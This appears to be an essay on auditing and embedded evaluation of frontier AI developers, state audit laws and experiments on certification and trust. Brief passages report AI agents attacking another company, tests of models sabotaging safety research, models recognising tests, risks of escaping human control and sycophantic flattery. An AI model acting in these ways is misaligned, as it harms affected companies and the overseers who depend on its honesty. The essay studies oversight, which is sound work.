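Because a general-purpose model has no single task to test, testers have mostly looked for particular dangers. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI testing bodies, examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They tested its abilities in biology, cyber attacks and software development, and how well its safeguards worked, but the results don't indicate how well it drafts contracts.

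Tests of a finished model also miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that developers use new models internally, often long before release, and that a model could do serious damage there. The risk also depends heavily on the developer's procedures, such as how it responds when a model misbehaves. Apollo Research's business is testing models, so it has an interest in wider access, but it gives a good example. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and the problem arose at a much earlier stage of development than outsiders normally test.

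Examining only the company could miss a dangerous product. The breast implant maker PIP had a certified quality system, and an AI developer with excellent procedures could still train a model that helps people make weapons. Aviation authorities certify both the design and the factory, and AI probably needs something similar. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tried a version of this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

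### What an audit would cover

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed plan for making such work routine. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would gain business from the plan. They want auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with outside standards and its own policies.

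The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions. The plan applies to developers whose models are within about a year of the best, but not to models that anyone can download.

To do this, auditors would need to see the model's internals, training records and figures on computing power used, and to interview staff. A company could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises. To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, setting waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and using standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want alternatives to having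 the company pay its auditor, and the Gujarat experiment supports such a change.

Developers change their models so often that an audit can be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. A buyer would need to check that a finding was still valid, as an employer might check a professional licence.

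### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The table gives illustrative conclusions about a developer's claim that AI has not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. The claim matters because models that quickly improve their successors could leave the company too little time for safety work.

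| Level | What the auditor depends on | What an outsider could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: the best of current practice | Tests of particular systems, and a good deal of information from the company | The claim holds for the models tested, if the company has described their use accurately. |
| AAL-2: a near-term goal for the leading companies | More internal records, and less of the company's word | The claim fits the evidence from across the company, but a determined company could have hidden something important. |
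| AAL-3: not yet feasible | Direct checks of more of what AAL-2 takes for granted | The claim is probably true unless the company went to great lengths to deceive the auditor. |
| AAL-4: not yet feasible | Enough verification to rule out significant deception | The claim holds even if the company had wanted to mislead everyone. |

An outsider, METR, has already examined a claim of this kind. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR had extensive private data, so its review seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 on this subject. The review covered only one kind of risk, so readers cannot infer from it that Anthropic protects its customers' data well.

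The auditor also has to settle what the claim means. In a related assessment, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the increase. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI might have added between 0.5 and 1. Without AI, the rate would have been between 1 and 1.5, so AI made progress between 1.3 and 2 times as fast. A company could therefore truthfully say that its progress had doubled even if AI was responsible for only part of the increase.

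### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

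*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes Anthropic's terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for these two OpenAI assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
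|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and test results | A handful of models, selected internal tests and safety documents |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; others only after OpenAI is involved | Terms not stated in the announcement |
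| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, but staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | A report that leaves out results on models OpenAI has not released |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

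All three assessors may tell readers about the redactions or how they affected the conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The other two assessors at OpenAI are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this resembles contract work. He welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

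Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that colleagues' remarks often reveal what an outsider has missed, but that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

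Anthropic gives its assessors more access, but this does not help the public much if the company then removes the evidence from the report. Under the terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The narrower redaction categories announced in October should leave more evidence in future reports, depending on how broadly Anthropic interprets "model architecture".

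Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, soon asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) answered the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to withhold the report from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument seems right, because Anthropic's stated worry is that rivals would learn from the material, and a secure reading room would deal with most of that.

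### Three state laws

So far, companies have given assessors access voluntarily. American states have begun to impose duties on the largest developers, but only Illinois requires an outside audit.

| Law | In force | Who must comply | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Mainly frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | The state, which can go to court |
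| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | The state |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to those in the other two states, plus a yearly audit | Independent auditors, as well as the state |

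The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares New York's terms with California's. In both states, the company writes its own framework for assessing and limiting severe risks. California also requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but a company may answer that it used none.

Morrison Foerster, a law firm, notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers. The law's value will depend on the standard auditors use. If they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a company with modest promises will pass easily, and one that promised more may fail. New York City's hiring law had a related flaw, since it required audits without setting a pass mark.

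Even so, an audit against a company's own promises would be useful. A company might promise in its framework to test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge before staff use it. At present, outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that it did. An auditor with access to dated test records could check whether the tests were done before staff used the model.

The fines are small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold. In California, losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than its fines did, but none of these laws requires developers to get a permit before releasing a model.

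### Skilled testers without legal powers

A government could check frontier models itself if it had the staff and the right to access them. Britain's AI Security Institute has the staff. It has tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), and few regulators could design such a test.

But the institute depends on developers for access, because no law requires them to provide it. Anthropic supplied a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release and let the testers read its models' full written reasoning. The testers did not have the full reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. This makes the results harder to compare, because a model's reasoning can show whether it identified a possible test when its answers do not.

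Voluntary access is also vulnerable to politics. For some weeks in autumn 2026, the White House asked companies to withhold models from the institute, which had no legal power to demand access. Parliament could give it that power, perhaps by making access a condition of selling a model in Britain. Such a law would strengthen the institute's position, but an American company might still obey its own government and delay the British launch.

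The United States has its own testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also began with voluntary agreements. Brundage and colleagues credit CAISI and the British institute with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. But in April 2026 the newsletter Transformer criticised government testing in an issue titled *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Later that year, companies signed a White House accord that commits them to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord may lead to more reviews, but it relies on outside organisations and does not give government testers a right of access.

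### Who should do the checking?

One option is a licensing agency, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended to the US Senate in 2023. A developer would need permission before it trained or released a powerful model. The agency could stop an unsafe release, which no assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI can do. But it would need many specialists, whom developers can pay far more, and it could easily build up a backlog. If it took six months to review each model, the developer would often have replaced the version under review before the agency reached a decision.

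Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a serious accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes. The private regulators would write many of the detailed rules themselves, unlike notified bodies in the EU, which check products against public rules.

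Developers would naturally prefer a lenient regulator, so the plan depends on the government's ability to spot one. That is hard when accidents are rare. Suppose a careful private regulator keeps the risk of a serious accident at 1% a year for each company, a lax one allows 5%, and each oversees four companies for five years. The chance of no accident in those 20 company-years is

careful: 0.99²⁰ = 82%  lax: 0.95²⁰ = 36%

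More than a third of lax regulators would therefore have a perfect record after five years. The government would also have to recheck a sample of the regulators' work, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and would need some experts of its own to do so. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms.

The third design is embedded examiners. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because a bank examiner works for a public authority that can give the bank orders, while METR can publish its opinion but cannot make anyone act on it. The designs can be combined, since Illinois could accept embedded assessors as auditors and a licensing agency could send its own.

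### Objections and replies

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end its access at will. Anthropic published its terms a month later, and the lack of a veto addresses part of his objection. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, which a captured assessor would be less likely to do. But Anthropic can still withdraw METR's access, and only a law could prevent that.

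Commercial ties may be more worrying than friendships. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture, a consultancy, also helps businesses deploy AI, so a damning report could hurt its sales. Anthropic admits nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. A levy on all large developers, paid into a common pool, would be better than bilateral deals.

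Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of audits is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to pass them.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly addresses this problem by proposing that developers make specific safety claims that an assessor can try to disprove. Assessors can check some claims, such as whether a company ran a promised test, without new science. For the rest, an honest assessor may often have to report that the evidence is inconclusive. Cotra's argument also counts against heavy redaction, since other scientists cannot improve methods they are not allowed to read about.

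Some proposals would reward audited companies with protection from lawsuits. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed this for developers certified by approved private bodies. Supporters say the protection would persuade companies to volunteer for audits, and that developers who meet a demanding standard deserve some legal certainty. But if an auditor were careless, people could be harmed by an unsafe system and left without compensation. A compromise would let a company cite an audit as evidence of care, while still letting victims show that the company was negligent or had misled the auditor. Shavell's reasons for combining regulation with liability seem to apply here. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection, but for auditors and researchers who act in good faith.

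Cost is less of a problem for small firms than it was with medical devices, because the state laws mainly cover companies with large revenues. If an audit cost $5 million, an invented figure, it would take 1% of revenue from a company at the $500 million threshold and 10% from one with $50 million. Exempting the smaller company makes sense commercially, but its model may be just as dangerous. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by what models can do. They also warn that if only some developers pay for audits, the careful ones will be at a disadvantage.

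The shortage of assessors may be the hardest objection to answer quickly. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and waiting periods for people who move from developers to auditors would shrink the pool further. Illinois passed its law about 18 months before 2028, little more time than Europe's notified bodies say they need to train a new assessor. Accenture's money and accreditation of new firms could help. If too few assessors are ready, Illinois will face the choice the EU faced with its AI Act, between postponing the duty and accepting weak audits.

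### Would audits sell more AI?

Brundage and colleagues expect audits to increase adoption. A bank or government department could rely on one shared assessment instead of paying for its own, and could later cite the audit as proof that it had chosen a model with reasonable care. Insurers might also offer cover that they now refuse. Without audits, they argue, Akerlof's problem recurs, because careless developers can make the same promises as careful ones at lower cost.

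It is plausible that audits increase adoption, but nobody seems to have measured whether an audit has changed anyone's decision to buy a frontier model. Businesses and consumers have widely adopted these models without required audits. An honest audit can also increase worry. NPR reports that METR's findings on the speed of Anthropic's research raised concern among AI researchers and led to calls for new regulation. That is a good outcome if the concern is justified, but it is unlikely to increase sales.

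Customers may not care much about such findings. A firm that uses a model to process invoices bears almost none of the risk that AI research will run out of control, but it has good reason to care whether thieves can steal its invoices or the model gets the totals wrong. If audits do affect purchases, they will probably do so first through their findings on security and accuracy, and at banks and hospitals that already have to justify their choice of suppliers.

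## Experiments and surveys: do rules change trust in AI and its use?

Audits of frontier models are too new to show whether they change what customers buy. Researchers have tested narrower versions of the question by telling managers about AI laws and by offering people AI tools with and without a certificate. Most of these experiments record what people say they would do, so it helps to compare their results with data on what firms and the public have done.

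### A thousand managers and four kinds of law

For *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019), Lee, Larsen and colleagues surveyed 1,245 American managers in August 2019. The managers worked in health care, retail and transport, at firms with at least 50 employees. Every manager read a short text about the spread of AI. The control group's text also mentioned concerns such as bias and safety, while the other managers read about one of four kinds of law, chosen at random. They all then said in how many business processes they would use AI the following year.

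| Law described | Effect on planned uses of AI |
|---|---|
| General AI law: a proposed act that would make firms disclose how their AI affects safety, bias and privacy | 16% fewer |
| Sector rules: the approach of the FDA, the road safety agency NHTSA or the Federal Trade Commission | A smaller fall, which could be chance |
| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | A fall at least as large as for the general law |
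| California's new privacy law | A fall, but a clear one only after adjusting for differences between managers and firms |

The average manager named 3.4 processes, and reading about the general law reduced this by 0.55. Most of the reduction came from firms with revenue below $10 million, as one would expect if much of the cost of compliance is fixed. All four texts led managers to attach more importance to safety. Those who read about the general law also planned to spend three percentage points more of their AI budget on strategy, and the total budget did not fall. Much of the extra money for strategy would otherwise have gone to training staff and buying AI packages. A firm that uses AI in fewer places after thinking harder about it may be responding as lawmakers intended.

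The reaction to existing law is the most interesting result, because those managers learned of no new duty. Lee and colleagues think the managers were unsure how existing laws apply to AI. The managers may also not have considered that someone might sue. In either case, part of the 16% fall probably reflects a sudden awareness of legal risk, which a new statute is not the only way to cause.

Lee and colleagues recommend tailoring rules to each industry because sector rules had a smaller effect overall. The results within industries weaken the case for this. In retail, all four texts cut planned use by 23% to 28%, including the one about the sector's own regulator. In transport, none had a measurable effect, and the text about NHTSA described an agency that wanted to remove barriers to innovation. The average for sector rules therefore combines a light regime with stricter ones.

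Managers spent about seven minutes on the survey and had nothing at stake. They also read only about obligations, and were not told that a certificate might reassure their customers or that rules might drive a careless competitor out of the market. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' summary of the version published in 2022, acknowledges that the study covers the costs of regulation and measures intentions. The survey also predates ChatGPT. In 2019 a firm often needed specialists to use AI, but an employee can now start with a subscription, so the 16% is a poor forecast of what a law would do today.

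Later research has done little to fill the gap. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies try to develop AI responsibly. Interviews were the main method, and only two studies ran controlled experiments.

### Why European firms hold back

Official statistics record actual use. The share of EU firms with ten or more employees that use AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, also asked firms that had considered AI why they did not use it. Of these firms, 70% lacked expertise, 54% cited legal uncertainty and only 18% thought AI would not be useful, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of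 Commerce and Industry.

The 54% applies only to firms that had considered AI. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on 24 industries in 15 EU countries, put the share of all firms with legal, ethical or privacy concerns at close to 10%. They then examined whether extensive use, meaning the use of at least three kinds of AI, was less common in industries where an obstacle was more common. The table shows how far extensive use fell, in standard deviations, when an obstacle was one standard deviation more common.

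| Obstacle | Average of 2021 to 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, ethical and privacy concerns | 0.16 | No clear link |
| Cost | 0.11 | No clear link |
| Lack of skills, data, compatible systems or a use for AI | No clear link | 0.27 |

Cette and colleagues suggest that firms worry about the law and the price when a technology is new, and later discover that they lack the people and data to use it well. Firms mentioned legal uncertainty more often in 2025 than in 2021, but it no longer helped to predict which industries used AI least, even though the EU AI Act had come into force in August 2024.

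The Act may still have had an effect. The study compares countries and industries that are all covered by the Act, so it would miss an effect that made every European firm slightly more cautious. Firms may also discover some obstacles only when they try to use AI, in which case adoption leads to complaints about those obstacles.

The Act is a poor explanation for differences within Europe, where 42% of Danish firms and 5.2% of Romanian firms used AI in 2025. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* argues that scarce capital and skills hold Europe back more than the Act does, and the figures on expertise fit that view. Other kinds of regulation may also matter. Cette and colleagues found less AI use where strict hiring and firing rules applied to industries with high staff turnover. They also found less where governments intervened more in digital markets,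 though they call this result only indicative. Neither finding is much evidence about safety rules, so even if regulation slows AI adoption in Europe, safety rules may not be the cause.

### Data protection and the cost of not knowing

The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It binds foreign companies that serve Europeans, so researchers can compare firms that depend heavily on European customers with firms that do not. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study of 61 countries in which the heavily dependent firms lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT service providers had no significant decline. Other studies found that some companies moved from radically new products to minor improvements. The benefits included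 more demand for privacy technology and, for some privacy laws, slightly more consumer trust.

Evidence from the GDPR supports the claim that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. It is a weaker guide to the effects of assurance, because the GDPR does not generally require an independent assessor to approve a product before sale. A small company therefore bears the cost without getting a certificate that might win it customers. Data on profits also do not directly measure adoption.

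This mixed record is part of Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen's case that uncertainty does more harm than regulation. The theory behind this is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system costs a firm €100,000 and would earn it €150,000 under light rules or €70,000 under strict ones, and that the two are equally likely. Buying now has an expected profit of €10,000. If the firm waits a year for the rules, it buys only if they are light, and its profit is then €50,000, minus perhaps €10,000 for the lost year. Waiting therefore has an expected profit of half of €40,000, or €20,000, so the firm waits even though it would expect to profit from buying now.

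But if the firm knew early enough that strict rules were coming, it would never buy the system, whereas uncertainty delays the purchase and may prevent it. Whether strict rules or uncertainty does more damage depends on how strict the rules are and how long the uncertainty lasts.

The evidence makes it plausible that uncertainty about rules slows AI adoption, but it does not show that uncertainty does more harm than strict rules. The sources behind the argument cover fields such as nanomedicine and corporate investment, and one concerns uncertainty about monetary policy, which is a different problem from unclear safety rules. Stern's study of medical devices is closer, but it did not vary how strict the rules were. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen suggest that some of the GDPR's effects may come from confusion about how to comply, but this is a possible interpretation of the results and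 was not measured separately. The best evidence on AI itself is the managers' reaction to existing law and the complaints of European firms.

### What the public says it wants

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between two invented regulatory proposals at a time. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random, a method called a conjoint experiment, so that they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

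People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. That gap was about four times as large as their preference for government regulation over self-regulation, or for international rules over national ones. But the preference for safety was not statistically clear in China, and Brazilians slightly preferred to leave regulation to technology firms. For AI in the workplace, which would include hiring tools, people had no clear preference between governments and firms.

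Stated trust in AI is fairly low, at least in medicine. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports that 44% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to provide reliable health information. Some people say regulation would help. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a Portuguese survey in which transparency and strong regulation came out as most important for building trust in government AI.

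Regulation would not necessarily make these people use AI more. Someone may want strict rules for police software without ever intending to use AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, trust in technology firms did not predict whether a person supported regulation. Asking people what would build trust also encourages them to name regulation, whether or not it would change their behavior.

### Varying the certificate

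*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring behaviour. The researchers asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person made six choices, each between two versions of the visit.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
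|---|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| A clinician is present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

Approval clearly mattered, though performance mattered nearly three times as much. The comparison somewhat understates the importance of approval, because respondents could take the AI's performance as a fact. A real patient would have to rely on the maker's claims, and a regulator's review is one of the few reasons to believe them.

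Respondents valued certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous American hospital, as much as FDA approval. This is encouraging for private assurance, but respondents weren't told what either body had checked, so they were presumably responding to the names. Both visits in each pair used AI and cost the same, so the experiment shows that approval can move patients from one AI tool to another, as Akerlof's theory requires of a certificate. It can't show that approval would persuade anyone who would rather avoid AI.

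Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, partly avoided that problem by also showing 340 American patients one label at a time for a smartwatch app that detects irregular heartbeats. Information about regulatory approval, accuracy, a doctor's oversight or the app's advantage over usual care raised the odds of a higher rating for trust or intended use by 47% to 73%. The patients came from a registry of research volunteers, who may be more open to new technology than most people.

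Experiments outside medicine have found less benefit from certificates. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much to let an adviser invest. On average, they gave €51,700 to an AI adviser with no quality mark, €54,500 to one with a certificate from the testing company TÜV, and €56,000 to one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. They gave a human adviser €59,700. The differences between the AI advisers could easily be due to chance, and people trusted the certified ones no more than the others. They reacted much more strongly to learning whether the investment had made or lost money.

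The study could still have missed a modest effect. Each group had about 130 people and their answers varied widely, so the 95% interval for the effect of the TÜV certificate runs from roughly €4,900 less to €10,400 more. The description of the certificate also warned that it did not guarantee that the adviser worked correctly, which may have made the certificate less reassuring.

An earlier study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system, except among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted a seal showing that the system had been formally verified, although this was the kind they understood least.

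The evidence is mixed, since other experiments have found that a simple label does increase trust and willingness to use AI. Tausch and colleagues cite one explanation, that a label helps only while trust is below a certain level. The setting probably matters too, since a patient choosing between two tools has a reason to notice that only one has approval.

Labels can also change people's impressions of AI without giving them better grounds for those impressions. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines that described car AI as one or the other. Calling it "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" did not significantly change their judgements of particular situations, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. Regulators should be wary of labels that have this effect without evidence to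 support them.

People's trust in an AI system can also change without much change in their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that flattered its users. The stronger warnings reduced trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people. Similarly, a certificate that makes users trust a system more may not change what they do.

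### Who watches the regulator?

People who respond to a certifier's name may be rewarding it for regulating well or only for being well known. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses game theory to show why this difference matters. In its model, users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to pay extra to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay for proper enforcement. Members of each group tend to copy whatever has worked best for others in that group.

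Let *x* be the share of users who adopt, *y* the share of developers who comply and *z* the share of regulators who enforce. Then

user's gain from adopting = *b* × (*y* + *ε*(1 − *y*))

developer's gain from complying = *uxz* − *c*

regulator's gain from enforcing = −*k* − *vx*(1 − *y*)

Here *b* is the benefit of safe AI, and *ε* is the fraction of it that unsafe AI provides, which is negative if unsafe AI does users more harm than good. The penalty for a developer caught breaking the rules is *u*, and *c* is the cost of complying. Enforcement costs the regulator *k*, plus *v* for each developer it punishes.

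The regulator always loses money by doing its job properly, because it receives the same funding from adoption either way. It therefore neglects it, and developers stop complying. Heavier penalties do not help because nobody imposes them. Users stay away if unsafe AI is harmful, but adopt it if it is still better than nothing.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers, but once every developer complies, regulators have no one to catch and relax enforcement again. In the second, users adopt AI only when its regulator has a good record, so a lax regulator loses its funding. The table shows a regulator's gain from continuing to enforce when all users have adopted AI and all developers comply, using the model's own values, with funding of 4.

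| Arrangement | Cost of enforcement | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot tell good regulators from bad | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| The same, with a reward for catching unsafe developers | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Users adopt only if the regulator has a good record | 0.5 | +3.5 |
| Users adopt only if the regulator has a good record | 5 | −1 |

In this model, regulation therefore produces warranted trust only if users can judge regulators and enforcement is affordable. The last row describes a problem of capacity, and Alalawi and colleagues suggest governments should invest in their own ability to assess AI. Carpenter's model of drug approval also depends on people believing the regulator is competent.

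The model makes the demanding assumption that users can see a regulator's true record. Participants in Wischnewski and colleagues' study responded to a seal according to whether they trusted its issuer, and that trust may have little to do with how well the issuer checks. Few patients could say which of Europe's notified bodies is the most careful. Hospitals, insurers and journalists might judge on their behalf, and Alalawi and colleagues want academics and commentators to help spread information about regulators' records. The model also leaves out that a regulator whose income depends on adoption would have a reason to hide its failures.

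Users can sometimes check an AI system themselves instead of relying on a regulator. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and choose how often to monitor its system. Some begin to trust the system after, say, three good results in a row. This is sensible for a tool that adds up invoices, but it would not help a job applicant, who sees one decision and has nothing to compare it with.

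### Rapid growth despite low trust

Use of AI has grown quickly. By 2026, 37% of German firms used AI, as did 73% of large ones, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 32.7% of people in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months. This growth came while the EU's high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply and fewer than half of the hospital patients surveyed trusted AI's health information.

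Opponents of new rules can reasonably say that adoption does not depend on trust in regulators, because people try a tool, find it useful and keep using it. On this view, compulsory assurance would add costs to something already spreading. The German investment experiment partly supports them, because results affected people's trust far more than certificates did.

Supporters of assurance reply that people mostly use AI where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter can read the letter before sending it, but a patient cannot check a diagnosis in the same way. If that is right, low trust may have little effect on AI's early growth and more on its spread into medicine or finance. The patient experiments are consistent with this, although nobody in them was ill or had to choose a real clinic.

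In Alalawi and colleagues' model, users adopt unregulated AI whenever they expect to gain from it, even if it is unsafe, so rapid adoption is not evidence of safety. But when enforcement is very expensive, users who insist on a good regulator can end up using less AI than they would have without one, and miss some that would have benefited them. The model leaves out people who are affected by AI but do not choose it, such as rejected job applicants. Adoption figures also leave them out, because they count a firm as an AI user whether it uses AI to draft emails or to screen candidates.
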